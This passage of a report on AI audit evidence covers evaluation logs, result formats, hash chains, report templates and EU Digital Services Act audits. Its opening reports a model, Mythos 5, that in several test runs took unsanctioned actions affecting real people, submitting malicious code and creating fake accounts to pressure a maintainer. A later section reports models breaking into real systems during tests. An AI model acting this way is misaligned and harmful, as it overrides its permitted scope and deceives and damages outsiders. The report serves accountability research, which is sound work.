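A checker may also want to know why a model acted as it did. The UK institute faced this question after testing Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, in July 2026. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and the testers had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

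In the stored transcripts, the model reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. This belief may explain the attack, but the transcripts alone could not show whether the model would have attacked without it.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by recreating the evaluation in simulation. In one version, they told the model that its target was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that this did not lower the rate of attacks. The model also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

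These results count against the idea that the model attacked only because of an honest mistake. They are not conclusive, because the model may not have believed what the researchers told it, and a simulated copy can differ from the original in ways that affect behaviour.

A transcript alone is not enough for a replay like this. The researchers must also be able to rebuild the instructions, tools and simulated network, and have access to the same model. They need many runs of each version, because even if the changed fact made no difference and the rate stayed at nine in 43, ten runs would include no unsanctioned actions about one time in ten.

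### Shared formats for results

A log is less useful if the checker's software cannot read it. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (Ojewale, Steed and colleagues, 2024), based on interviews with 35 audit practitioners, found that they often adapt existing tools or build their own. Some tools can read other tools' files. For example, software from Transluce, another evaluation organisation, imports Inspect logs.

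Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *Every Eval Ever*, propose a common format for results from any source. They provide converters for logs from Inspect and two other frameworks, HELM and lm-eval-harness, and a public database of converted results. Their format complements Inspect's:

| | Inspect log | *Every Eval Ever* record |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | Tests run with Inspect | Results from any framework, paper or leaderboard |
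| Individual answers | In the log by default | In an optional second file |
| Who ran the test | No standard field | The developer, a third party or the contributor |
| Missing settings | Rare, because the software fills them in | Common, and visible as gaps |
| Corrections | Edits to the file, with author and reason | A separate correction or retraction; the original stays |

The field for who ran the test is especially useful to a certifier, who needs to separate self-assessments from third-party results.

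Without such details, two scores with the same label may not be comparable. One model, LLaMA 65B, has published scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test of general knowledge because the evaluators used different software. Even a standard formula can be ambiguous. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is

perplexity = exp(L / N)

where L is the total prediction error and N is the length of the text. Some programs count N in tokens and others in words. For the model Llama-2-7B, Batzner and colleagues obtained 5.47 by the first method and 8.79 by the second from the same total error. A checker who knows both counts can convert one figure into the other.

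The database covers 22,235 models, but most of its records are incomplete. In 98 per cent of rows, the source did not identify the service used to run the model. The largest sources dominate this figure. When the researchers gave each of the 31 source formats equal weight, 27 per cent of rows identified the service and 23 per cent gave the temperature. A common format can show which details are missing, but it cannot recover them if nobody recorded them.

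Comparing individual answers can sometimes explain a difference that total scores don't. Batzner and colleagues ran three models on 14 HELM tests and compared each answer with the official one. On one reasoning test, some official answers were blank and had scored zero, while the new runs produced text and scored slightly higher. On another, the two runs had used different questions despite following the same recipe.

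### Fairness metrics that developers did not log

Evaluation frameworks record what their designers expected people to need. Developers who write their own logging code have to decide what to record, and *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (2025) suggests that they rarely record information about fairness.

The researchers searched GitHub, a site where developers share code, for projects that used any of 20 software libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability and security. After removing duplicates, tutorials and small projects, they had 85 left. These projects contained 5,733 calls to the libraries. Fairness accounted for 118 of the calls, in 14 projects.

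The researchers then extracted 2,937 relevant logging statements, the lines of code that tell a program to record something. They drew a sample of 340, in proportion to the logging tools used, and two of them classified each statement:

| What the statement recorded | Number |
|---|---|
| No metric, such as debugging messages | 249 |
| Training settings | 48 |
| Model performance | 17 |
| Model weights | 15 |
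| Unclear | 11 |

None recorded a fairness metric. So some projects had calculated them, or at least contained code to do so, but the sample showed no sign that they logged the results.

The sample does not prove that nobody logged them, because finding none in 340 statements is statistically compatible with a true share of up to about 0.9 per cent, or roughly 26 of the 2,937 statements. Developers may also have saved fairness results in notebooks or reports, which the study did not count as logs. The researchers also emailed a survey to 2,735 developers, but only 22 replied.

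An auditor can calculate a missing metric later if the log contains each decision and each person's group. Otherwise, the auditor has to collect the data again.

### How to detect later edits

When a reviewer changes a score in an Inspect log, the file keeps the old value along with the reviewer's name and reason. But this history is in the same file as the score, and Inspect's documentation warns that whoever wrote a log "controls every field in it", so a dishonest auditee could rewrite both. The documentation describes no built-in signature or chain of hashes that would expose the change.

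A hash chain links each record to all the records before it. If H is the hash function, r₁, r₂ and so on are the records, and h₀ is an agreed starting value, then

hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

Suppose the CV test produces 400 records, and someone later changes record 120 from "rejected" to "selected". This changes h₁₂₀, which changes h₁₂₁, and so on to h₄₀₀. Anyone who kept the original h₄₀₀ can recompute the chain and see that the final hash no longer matches.

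If the auditee holds the only copy of the chain, it offers no protection, because the auditee can edit the log and use a program to recalculate all 400 hashes in an instant. The auditee therefore has to give the final hash to someone else as soon as the run ends, such as the auditor or a timestamping service, which signs the hash with the date and time. The service receives only the hash, so the log's contents stay private. In the *ReproBridge* case, where someone changed a "fail" to a "pass" and backdated the files, a timestamped hash from the day of the run would have exposed the edit.

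An auditee that waits a week to deposit a hash of its log could alter the log in the meantime. During a long test, it can deposit a hash every few minutes.

Hash chains and timestamps cannot reveal a run that nobody logged. Suppose a system has a 20 per cent chance of passing a test by luck. If the auditee runs the test five times, the chance of at least one pass is 67 per cent. The auditee can then log only a passing run, with an intact chain and a genuine timestamp. Hashes also cannot show that a record was true when someone wrote it.

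To find missing runs, the auditor needs a count from outside the log. If an independent provider hosts the model, its bill might show 2,000 requests when the log contains 400. The auditor can also issue a number before each run and require the auditee to account for every number, including those for failed runs. This works only if the auditee cannot run the test without a number, so it is safest for the auditor to run the test.

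Records can also go missing by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 stored transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests, and found three. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Staff came across the set in August while preparing material for METR, an outside evaluator. The logs had existed, but the first search did not start from a complete list of them. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents of similar severity.

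### Privacy, leaked questions and storage

Full logs often contain personal data, such as the name, address and work history in a CV or medical details in a chatbot conversation. Dubois and colleagues list filtering out this information as one of the steps in preparing logs for analysis.

Redaction can also destroy evidence. If an auditor removes each applicant's sex, nobody can recalculate the impact ratio. Removing names is safer, but the names may have affected a hiring model's output. A sensible compromise is to keep the complete log under restricted access and give other readers a copy with codes in place of names.

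Records can be redacted without breaking the hash chain if the auditor first hashes each record and then builds the chain from those hashes. If someone later deletes a record, its hash remains and the rest of the chain can still be checked. Each record should include a random value that the auditor deletes with it. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short entry such as "woman, rejected" and confirm the guess by hashing it.

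Publishing a log can also spoil the test, because developers may train later models on the questions and answers, deliberately or not. High scores would then partly reflect memorization. An auditor can publish the totals and a hash of each question, and show the questions only to certifiers and other approved checkers. The hashes let two evaluators confirm that they used the same questions. Batzner and colleagues matched examples this way when comparing their runs with HELM's.

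When access is restricted, fewer people can look for mistakes. Barenstein found the error in ProPublica's COMPAS data because anyone could download the individual records. Once auditors retire a set of questions, they should therefore publish the full log, unless the log contains personal data or dangerous instructions.

Storage is the weakest of the three objections, although a single log can reach several gigabytes. Agent logs grow quickly because each call to the model usually repeats the whole conversation so far. If every call adds one message, 100 calls send 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 messages, only 100 of them distinct. Recent versions of Inspect store repeated messages once and compress files better, which together shrink typical agent logs to about a tenth of their size. Rerunning tests usually costs more than storing their logs. Batzner and colleagues estimate that reproducing the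 runs in their database would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

Deciding how long to keep a log is harder. The AI Act sets a six-month minimum for system logs, but providers must keep technical documentation, including test logs, for ten years. US financial auditors must keep their working papers for seven years. European data protection law, however, forbids keeping personal data for longer than necessary. An auditor could keep the full log while the certificate is valid and anyone can still challenge it, then delete the personal details and keep the scores, groups, settings and hashes. After that, a checker could recompute the impact ratio but could no longer re-mark the answers.

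## Report templates: Audit Cards and a prototype assurance report

Most people who rely on an audit read only the report, not the evaluation log, and auditors have no standard format for it. Brundage and colleagues found that public reports on outside tests of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, vary widely in structure and substance. The results usually appear in the developer's own system card, a document published with a new model, and the card often gives little detail about what the outside evaluators did.

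Researchers have proposed several templates to make reports more complete and easier to compare. The EU already requires one for audits of large online platforms.

### What an Audit Card contains

Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, proposed a template for the context of an evaluation. They based it on 25 earlier papers and refined it through interviews with people who design, write or use evaluations. It has six fields, and they used these to score 20 existing reports from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive):

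| Field | What the auditor should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Expertise, training, accreditation and background | 0.75 |
| What | The system version, the risks at issue, what the audit excluded, and which changes would make it obsolete | 1.25 |
| How | The method, why it suits the purpose, and how to read the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | How much of the system the auditors could see, and their time, staff and computing power | 0.35 |
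| Integrity | Who chose and paid the auditors, their other ties to the developer, and any confidentiality agreement | 0.15 |
| Review and communication | Who checked the work, how readers can report errors, and who receives which findings | 1.10 |

The auditor should also explain the reasons and assumptions behind the work, and the limitations of the work. An auditor of a hiring tool might assume, for example, that next year's applicants will resemble last year's.

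The access field helps readers judge how much weight to give a clean result. If auditors found no serious faults after three days of typing questions into a chatbot, they may have lacked the time or access to find any. The same result would be more reassuring after two months with the model's weights and training records.

An Audit Card can be a section of an existing report, and the auditor can redact confidential details. Staufer and colleagues refer auditors to other guidance for the technical method. A checker therefore could not recompute an impact ratio from a complete card alone and would still need the metric record and the evaluation log.

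### What existing reports leave out

The 20 reports date from 2023 to 2025 and come from developers and outside evaluators. The scores measure how openly the evaluators described their work, not the quality of that work. A report could earn full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and justifying the lack of review.

Integrity was the weakest field. Only three reports, all from developers, gave any information about it, mostly about contracts with the people whose scores served as a human comparison. The seven reports by outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research, and the UK and US government institutes) all scored zero. Readers could not learn from these reports who had chosen or paid the evaluators.

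Only seven of the 20 reports described the evaluators' access or resources. Twelve described the evaluators' expertise, but only three described their background. None stated what would make the findings obsolete, such as substantial further training of the model.

Staufer and colleagues published every score, so readers can check their averages. They give an average of 0.56 for how well the reports explained their assumptions, but the 20 scores in their table average 0.60. They probably left out the two joint reports by the UK and US institutes, since the average without those is 0.56. The error doesn't affect their conclusions.

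Rules and policies gave evaluators little reason to do better. Of 21 governance documents, including laws, voluntary standards and company policies, only eight required or recommended reporting on integrity and two on access and resources. None of the six company policies covered access. Some of these documents have since changed, and the EU entry was based partly on a draft.

In 2026, *Evaluation Cards* found similar gaps in a much larger collection of about 102,000 published results. Of these, 96.5 per cent lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. Where a developer and a third party had both reported results, the developers supplied none of these settings and the third parties supplied 16.6 per cent of them.

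### A prototype that ends in a rating

Kim and colleagues designed a procedure for the whole examination, from the first interview to the final report. They call it "assurance" because it covers how an organisation built the system as well as how the system performs, and because it is meant to help the organisation improve. It has four parts:

- The **responsibility matrix** sets six groups, from leaders to affected communities, against the stages of a project. It shows who should have been involved at each stage.
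- The **interview protocol** lists questions for each role. For example, assessors ask leaders which alternatives to AI they considered, and ask developers how they chose their metrics.
- The **maturity matrix** has 41 rows, such as data collection and monitoring. Assessors rate each row twice, once for the process and once for the outcome, on a four-level scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".
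- The **report template** covers the scope, the people interviewed, the documents reviewed, the ratings, the basis for them and the recommendations.

The assessors then give each stage, and the system as a whole, a rating from 1 to 4:

| Rating | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Too little access to reach a judgement |
| 2 | Falls short of basic industry expectations |
| 3 | Meets basic expectations, without evidence of best practice |
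| 4 | Meets best practice |

The worst stage determines the overall rating. If assessors give 81 of the 82 entries in the matrix the top level and one "lagging", the system gets a 2, so good results elsewhere cannot offset a serious fault. But a system with one poorly documented stage gets the same overall rating as one that fails throughout, so readers also need the full matrix, which the template includes.

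The rule on access creates a loophole. If the assessors cannot rate one row, the overall rating is 1 ("inadequate access"), even if they have found serious faults elsewhere. An organisation that expects a 2 could therefore withhold a document to get a 1 instead. A certifier should treat a 1 as a reason to refuse a certificate.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two real systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm, which had already withdrawn it. The other, which was still being tested, was a tool to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed four people about the first and seven about the second.

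The interviews revealed that the firm had built the tagging tool partly because its leaders wanted to show that they were doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the project was feasible. One of the tool's designers described "building something that no one was asking for". At the housing agency, a user of the tool wanted to know how it affected people in need of housing but had no way to find out. The same user struggled with some interview questions and doubted that people seeking housing would understand them at all.

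These trials tested only part of the procedure, because the researchers did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation. They could not properly rate outcomes, and under the template's rules both systems would have received a 1 for inadequate access.

Six experts in AI auditing and governance also reviewed the design. Most found it sound and thought professionals could learn it easily. Some warned that different assessors might reach different judgements, and the trials did not measure this variation. One could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The accounting firm PwC, which has a commercial interest in assurance, sponsored the university centre that helped fund the research.

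### Met or not met

In the criterion audit that Lam and colleagues proposed in 2024, the auditor decides whether the auditee has met each criterion on a fixed list. The auditor verifies the auditee's evidence, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation. The published report must give the verdict on each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion.

Their version for New York City's hiring law has 14 criteria. Eight concern the analysis of disparate impact. The other six, three on governance and three on the auditee's own risk assessment, go beyond what the law expressly requires. More detailed sub-criteria guide the auditor's judgement. For example, the auditee has to justify what it counts as selection, such as an invitation to interview or a job offer.

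A narrative report has no such list, and might say that a company's new head of responsible AI "works closely with product teams to reduce bias". A criterion audit requires the person accountable for bias to have influence over changes to the product. If the new head has no such influence under the company's documents, the auditor has to mark that requirement as not met, even if the head does work closely with product teams.

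The verdicts need a narrative alongside them, because a narrative is better for describing problems that no criterion anticipated. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a hiring tool displays candidates over several pages, and recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first. An auditor who learns this should ask whether the impact ratio accounts for page position.

The verdicts are also only as strict as the criteria. Because New York's law sets no minimum impact ratio, the relevant criterion requires the auditee only to disclose its ratios. A reader who sees 14 "met" verdicts may wrongly conclude that the tool treats groups similarly.

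Financial auditors have four standard types of opinion, including a disclaimer for when they cannot reach one. AI auditors have no widely accepted equivalent, so one firm's "pass" may not mean the same as another's. Lam and colleagues work for BABL AI, a company that has sold audits of this kind since 2022.

### STREAM, a standard for one type of test

A template can be more specific if it covers only one kind of evaluation. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether an AI model has knowledge or skills that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They consulted 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

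A developer earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting the fuller one. For the model version, the minimum is to state which version the developer tested, whether it released that version, and which safeguards were on. To earn the full point, a developer that did not test the released version must also estimate how that version differs in capability from the one it tested.

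The information has to be in the report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details published elsewhere. If a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer can show it to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* applied STREAM to reports on three models from spring 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly satisfied by at least one report, but no report satisfied any of the other seven. For example, no developer gave a sample question or specified what evidence would have changed its conclusion.

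A test result can mislead when the report doesn't explain how the test's format might affect it. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59 per cent on a test of solving problems in virology experiments, the same as the older o1, which suggested that o3 was no more capable. OpenAI stated that it had used a version of the test with one correct answer to each question, but did not explain how this might affect the result. SecureBio, which designed the test, later recommended a harder version in which the model has to identify every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35 per cent.

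### Rewriting a weak finding

Suppose an audit report on a hiring tool contains the sentence "The model performed fairly across groups." A reader cannot check it, because it does not identify the groups, the metric or the data. A traceable version might read:

> Between 1 March and 31 May 2026, version 4.2 of the tool selected 172 of 400 women (43 per cent) and 250 of 500 men (50 per cent) who applied to one employer. The impact ratio for women was 0.86, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.75 to 0.99. This meets the minimum of 0.80 we set on 12 February, but the sample is too small to rule out a ratio below 0.80 among similar applicants. We left out 60 applicants of unknown sex, 20 of whom the tool selected. Including them could lower the ratio for this period to as little as 0.75, depending on their sex. We did not examine race, age or disability, or whether the tool selected the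 best-qualified people. Run 17 of the evaluation log contains all 960 decisions and the settings, and the metric record gives our reasons for choosing the impact ratio.

Each detail gives the reader something to check or a reason for caution:

| Detail | What a reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| Metric and counts | Divide 0.43 by 0.50 and confirm the ratio |
| Dates and employer | Compare the totals with the employer's own records |
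| Version and run number | Find the stored decisions, and check whether the employer still uses that version |
| Confidence interval | See that the tool passed but that the result is uncertain |
| Missing applicants and untested groups | Avoid claiming more than the audit supports |

The confidence interval is the detail that most changes what a result means. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, written by Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) for an international network of government AI evaluators, recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74 to 89 per cent, so another model that scores 87 per cent may be no better.

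In the rewritten finding, the auditor gives the evidence on one kind of disparity instead of calling the tool fair. Readers who care about another kind can see that the auditor did not test for it.

### The risk of box-ticking

A template may encourage auditors to fill in fields without thinking about them. Lam and colleagues warn that overly restrictive legal requirements can reduce an audit to a checklist, and that auditees may look for the most lenient auditor. Kim and colleagues worry that organisations will go through the process for show. ISED expects evaluators to use templates more often but cautions that rigid ones can encourage gaming.

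A field can also look complete when little thought went into it. In Staufer and colleagues' review, 18 of the 20 reports acknowledged limitations, but usually in general terms not tied to particular choices of method. For example, a statement such as "Results may not generalise to all settings" would fit almost any audit.

McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by asking narrow questions. An auditor can answer "How was the test developed?" with a vague paragraph, but has to answer "Did someone independent review the answer key?" with a yes or a no. The researchers acknowledge that a badly flawed evaluation can still satisfy STREAM, because the standard covers only the reporting.

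The main argument for templates is that they make omissions easy to see. A reader may not notice that a well-written narrative omits who paid the auditor, but an empty field is obvious. Templates also make reports easier to compare. The three developers in the STREAM comparison all used versions of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

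A common template would also help show whether reporting is improving. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found that reporting quality had declined, but the researchers who applied STREAM had the impression that reports had become more detailed.

On balance, the case for templates is stronger. Auditors can write empty phrases in a narrative too, where they are harder to spot. But someone has to read the answers and reject the vague ones, which also takes judgement. When two analysts independently applied STREAM to the same reports, they sometimes disagreed, and a few cases went to a majority vote.

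Templates also take time to complete, which is a particular burden for small auditing firms. *Evaluation Cards* argues that people have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand, and uses software to gather details from published sources instead. This saves work, but the software cannot collect information that nobody has published, such as who paid an auditor when that is undisclosed.

None of these studies shows that templates improve audits. Staufer and colleagues measured what was missing from reports written before their template existed, and the three reports in the STREAM comparison also predate that standard. Kim and colleagues describe their results as exploratory and say that a proper test would compare their procedure with existing practice in a randomised study that followed organisations over time. A quicker experiment could give auditors the same evidence with several errors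 planted in it, randomly assign a template to half of the auditors, and count the errors each group found.

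## Audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act

Under Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), the companies behind the largest online platforms and search engines must pay an independent auditor to check their compliance with the act at least once a year. They must publish the report, which has to follow a set template. The first two rounds of reports came out in late 2024 and late 2025, and companies had published some of the third round by 1 December 2026. Several audit firms have therefore applied the same template to the same legal duties.

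The rule covers services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about 10 per cent of the population. The Commission, the EU's executive, designates these services and enforces the act against them. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the list includes services from Meta, Google, TikTok and Zalando and, since August 2026, ChatGPT, which the Commission classes as a search engine. A newly designated service's first audit period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the auditor must finish the report within a year of that start. ChatGPT's first report should therefore be complete by about December 2027.

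### What the auditor must do

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which the European Commission adopted in October 2023, sets the detailed rules. Before hiring an auditor, the company must check that the firm is independent. It should look especially for other services the firm has sold it, such as consultancy on the audited systems or private compliance tests. The firm that audits the company's accounts may still carry out the audit. If the same auditor returns the next year, the report must explain how the firm stayed objective.

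The auditor has to reach each conclusion with "reasonable assurance", which the regulation defines as a high but not absolute level. To decide how much work this takes, the auditor first estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. That risk has three parts:

- **Inherent risk** is the risk that the company breaks the rule, given the kind of service it runs and the kind of duty.
- **Control risk** is the risk that the company's own checks fail to prevent or correct a misstatement.
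- **Detection risk** is the risk that the auditor misses the misstatement.

Financial auditors often calculate overall audit risk by multiplying inherent risk, control risk and detection risk. If the inherent risk is 0.8 and the control risk 0.5, an auditor who wants an overall risk of at most 5 per cent can accept a detection risk of up to 0.05 / (0.8 × 0.5), or 12.5 per cent. The regulation does not require such figures, but it likewise requires an auditor who finds weak controls to test more.

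The auditor must test the company's internal controls and analyse evidence on every duty. Tests of the algorithms themselves are compulsory only where the auditor has reasonable doubts or considers a test necessary. The tests suggested in the regulation include independently reproducing the company's accuracy figures, running the system in a simulated environment and collecting data from the live service.

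The report must give the criteria, how much error the auditor will tolerate, the tests planned before the work began, any later changes to the plan, and the reasons for the size of each sample. Test results and the contract with the company go in annexes. As written, these requirements cover most of a metric record and part of the working papers.

The auditor reaches one of three conclusions for each duty: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor cannot reach a conclusion, they must explain why in the report.

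Companies publish the report within three months of the audit, according to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. Unless the opinion is fully positive, they must also publish an "audit implementation report" that explains how they will follow the auditor's recommendations or why they will not. The auditor does not necessarily check this response. In X's published audit report (2025), the auditor states that X's implementation report was outside the examination.

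### One duty in the YouTube audit

Article 27(3) of the act concerns recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos each person sees. A platform that offers several versions of its recommender system must let users select one and switch at any time. The control must be "directly and easily accessible" from the part of the service where the recommendations appear.

The accounting firm EY audited YouTube's compliance in the first round. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a US research centre, set out the steps in the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *From Ambiguity to Accountability*:

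| Stage | In the published report |
|---|---|
| Criterion | The legal duty, with no definition of "directly and easily accessible" |
| Procedure | Seven steps, including interviews with managers, screenshots, a review of code and documents, and a comparison of recommendations before and after changing the options |
| Evidence | A statement that the user's choice influences the main parameters of the system |
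| Conclusion | Positive |

Outside readers cannot trace the auditors' conclusions back to the evidence. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond the Checkbox* that the report does not measure how much the recommendations changed. Holznagel (2025) makes a similar complaint about EY's audit of Facebook in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*: the auditors did not disclose which interfaces, test accounts or click-paths they tried.

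To tell whether a setting changes recommendations, an auditor also has to measure how much they vary when the setting stays the same. Suppose the auditor loads 50 recommended videos, switches off the use of viewing history and loads 50 more, of which 30 are the same. If two loads with no change of setting share only 32 videos, ordinary variation accounts for nearly all of the difference. Readers need both overlap figures, along with the number of accounts and the date.

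EY may have recorded them. The regulation requires auditors to annex their test results, and the public versions that Solarova and colleagues studied omitted confidential annexes. The Commission may therefore have an audit trail that the public cannot see.

The report also limits what its conclusion covers. In it, Google's management states that the company evaluated its own compliance and is responsible for its controls. EY gives no assurance on the "design, operation, and monitoring" of YouTube's algorithms because, it says, algorithms may not always work as intended and may carry their programmers' biases. Holznagel argues that these risks are a reason to examine the algorithms more closely. KPMG and Deloitte included similar disclaimers in their audits of TikTok and LinkedIn.

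### The same duty on other platforms

Auditors of other platforms used different definitions and different evidence for Article 27(3), as the Knight-Georgetown Institute and Solarova and colleagues found:

| Platform and auditor | Platform's definition of "easily accessible" | What the auditor reported doing |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube (EY) | None | Compared recommendations before and after a change |
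| Facebook (EY) | Intuitive, reliable and easy-to-find entry points | Confirmed that the option existed and was easy to reach |
| Pinterest (EY) | A pop-up on the home page, then a setting two clicks away | Checked in code and documents that opting out affected the system |
| Snapchat (EY) | Available to all users | Inspected the code behind the setting, and related documents |
| TikTok (KPMG) | Redacted | Examined the options, but could not confirm that they worked all year |
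| X (FTI Consulting) | None | Reviewed public and internal documents; some details redacted |

EY alone worked with three definitions of "easily accessible". Snap's definition set no limit on how many clicks it could take to reach a setting, although Snap separately defined "directly" to mean that users can find the setting.

KPMG's audit of TikTok shows how a stricter auditor can make a platform look worse. The Knight-Georgetown Institute quotes KPMG as finding that TikTok's options did alter the recommendations. But KPMG said it could not establish this for the whole period, because it lacked enough evidence about all of TikTok's changes to the system. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received a negative conclusion where its auditor admitted such limits, while YouTube and Meta received positive ones despite similar difficulties. A comparison of YouTube's recommendations before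 and after one change could not have covered the whole year either. A ranking of platforms by their audit conclusions would therefore partly reflect how strict their auditors were.

The audits also differ on other duties. Platforms may not show advertisements based on profiling to users whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be minors. EY reported that YouTube sorted adults from minors with "reasonable accuracy", but gave no accuracy figure. For Facebook, EY accepted users' stated age, so a 13-year-old who enters a false birth year counts as an adult. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms popular with influencers on the duty to let users label paid promotions. The platforms' auditors judged all eight compliant, although they understood the duty differently and some checked it more rigorously than others.

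Most of these methods come from financial auditing. Auditors inspect documents, interview managers, and watch or repeat a process. Solarova and colleagues consider these methods unsuited to software that changes constantly, and documents can also be wrong. In earlier research that they cite, TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34 per cent of the videos it showed to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to measure what the system does by using simulated accounts, which is their own field of research. Mosnar and colleagues' experience with TikTok shows how hard such tests are to repeat, but the tests would produce logs that a second auditor could check.

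### Two rounds of opinions

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) is the fullest count, covering 23 reports from the second round and comparing them with those from the first. KPMG sells these audits, so it has an interest in how people see them.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 19 | 23 |
| Reports with a negative overall opinion | 84% | 83% |
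| Conclusions on single duties: positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

In the second round, 19 platforms received a negative overall opinion. Stripchat, a pornography site, received a positive opinion, and Snapchat received a positive opinion with comments. The auditors of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion.

Even the count of negative opinions depends on how one reads the reports. The 84 per cent for the first round corresponds to 16 of the 19 reports, but another KPMG article gives 18. Gjorgjiev (2026) explains that every report except Wikipedia's included negative conclusions. The lower figure probably leaves out reports that had negative conclusions but no overall opinion.

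The overall opinion is not very informative because a single failure makes it negative. The first-round auditors worked from a list of 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*, though not all of them apply to every service. A platform with a 98 per cent chance of passing each of 100 independent checks would have an 87 per cent chance of failing at least one.

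The conclusions on individual duties are more useful, but the percentages in the table exclude cases where auditors withheld a conclusion. In the second round, 18 per cent of audits reached no conclusion on the duty to assess "systemic" risks, such as harm to minors or elections.

Negative conclusions were most common where auditors could compare records with a fairly definite requirement. In the second round, 43 per cent of platforms failed the duty to promptly tell people who reported illegal content what was decided and how to challenge it. Only 5 per cent failed the much vaguer duty to assess systemic risks, while 45 per cent passed it with comments. KPMG attributes the many comments to the broad and subjective wording of the law.

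DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reviewed all 19 first-round reports and found that, on systemic risks, auditors mostly checked that a company had a documented process and had linked each risk to a response. Only X received any negative conclusions. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) studied how auditors of 19 services verified the companies' transparency data and also found significant problems.

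The rise in positive conclusions is hard to interpret. For recommender systems, the share of negative conclusions fell from 13–25 per cent, depending on the duty, to zero. Platforms may well have improved, and KPMG notes that they now disclose the systems' main parameters more successfully. But auditors may also have become more lenient, and KPMG found that some reports did not consistently describe how the auditor had tested compliance with each duty.

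### Who decides what the law means

The act leaves many of its terms undefined, so someone has to define them before an auditor can test compliance with them. EY's contract with Meta left the definitions to Meta and ruled out legal opinions by EY. Meta defined a "timely" decision on a user's complaint as one made within 72 hours. It defined posting illegal content "frequently" as seven violations in a year. After the seventh, it blocks the user's content in the country concerned for 24 hours.

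Holznagel objects that an auditor who accepts such definitions is checking compliance with the company's version of the law. He found no case in the Facebook audit where EY rejected one. Campaigners had complained that Facebook and Instagram users who chose recommendations without profiling did not stay on that setting. EY did not mention the problem, and Holznagel suspects it never worked out what the duty to offer this choice required.

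The auditors can cite the European Commission's regulation, which bases the audit criteria on benchmarks that the company supplies. If a platform meets its benchmark but the auditor has reservations about the benchmark, the regulation's preamble prescribes a "positive with comments" opinion. Holznagel argues that Article 37 still requires the auditor to assess compliance with the act, so the regulation can only mean that auditors may use the company's measurements. His reading would produce better audits, but the regulation's wording supports the auditors more than he allows.

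An auditor can still set a benchmark independently. To judge whether X's terms and conditions were clear, FTI applied specific readability tests and published the standard it used, so readers who disagree with that standard can apply another to the same text. Publishing the company's definitions also helps, because a regulator can reject a threshold of seven violations more easily than an unexplained "frequently".

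### Conclusions withheld during investigations

In the first round, EY gave no conclusion on 14 of Facebook's duties, and KPMG gave none on six of TikTok's. The Commission was investigating both Meta and TikTok. EY said it could not be confident that it had enough information, because the investigations might produce significant contrary evidence. It added that Meta had cooperated fully.

Holznagel calls these gaps illegitimate because the duties under investigation are the ones that most need an audit. The regulation lets an auditor reach no conclusion if the report explains why. But it also treats outside signs of risk as a reason for more testing, and an open investigation seems to be such a sign. FTI faced the same situation with X and did reach a conclusion, reporting that it had seen no evidence that X's risk assessments were "robust and effective".

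Auditors have not agreed on how an investigation should affect the overall opinion either. According to KPMG, X received no negative conclusion on any duty in the second round, but its auditor gave a negative overall opinion because of the number of open investigations. This does not follow from the regulation, which requires at least one negative conclusion for a negative overall opinion. The auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion, also because of the number of open investigations.

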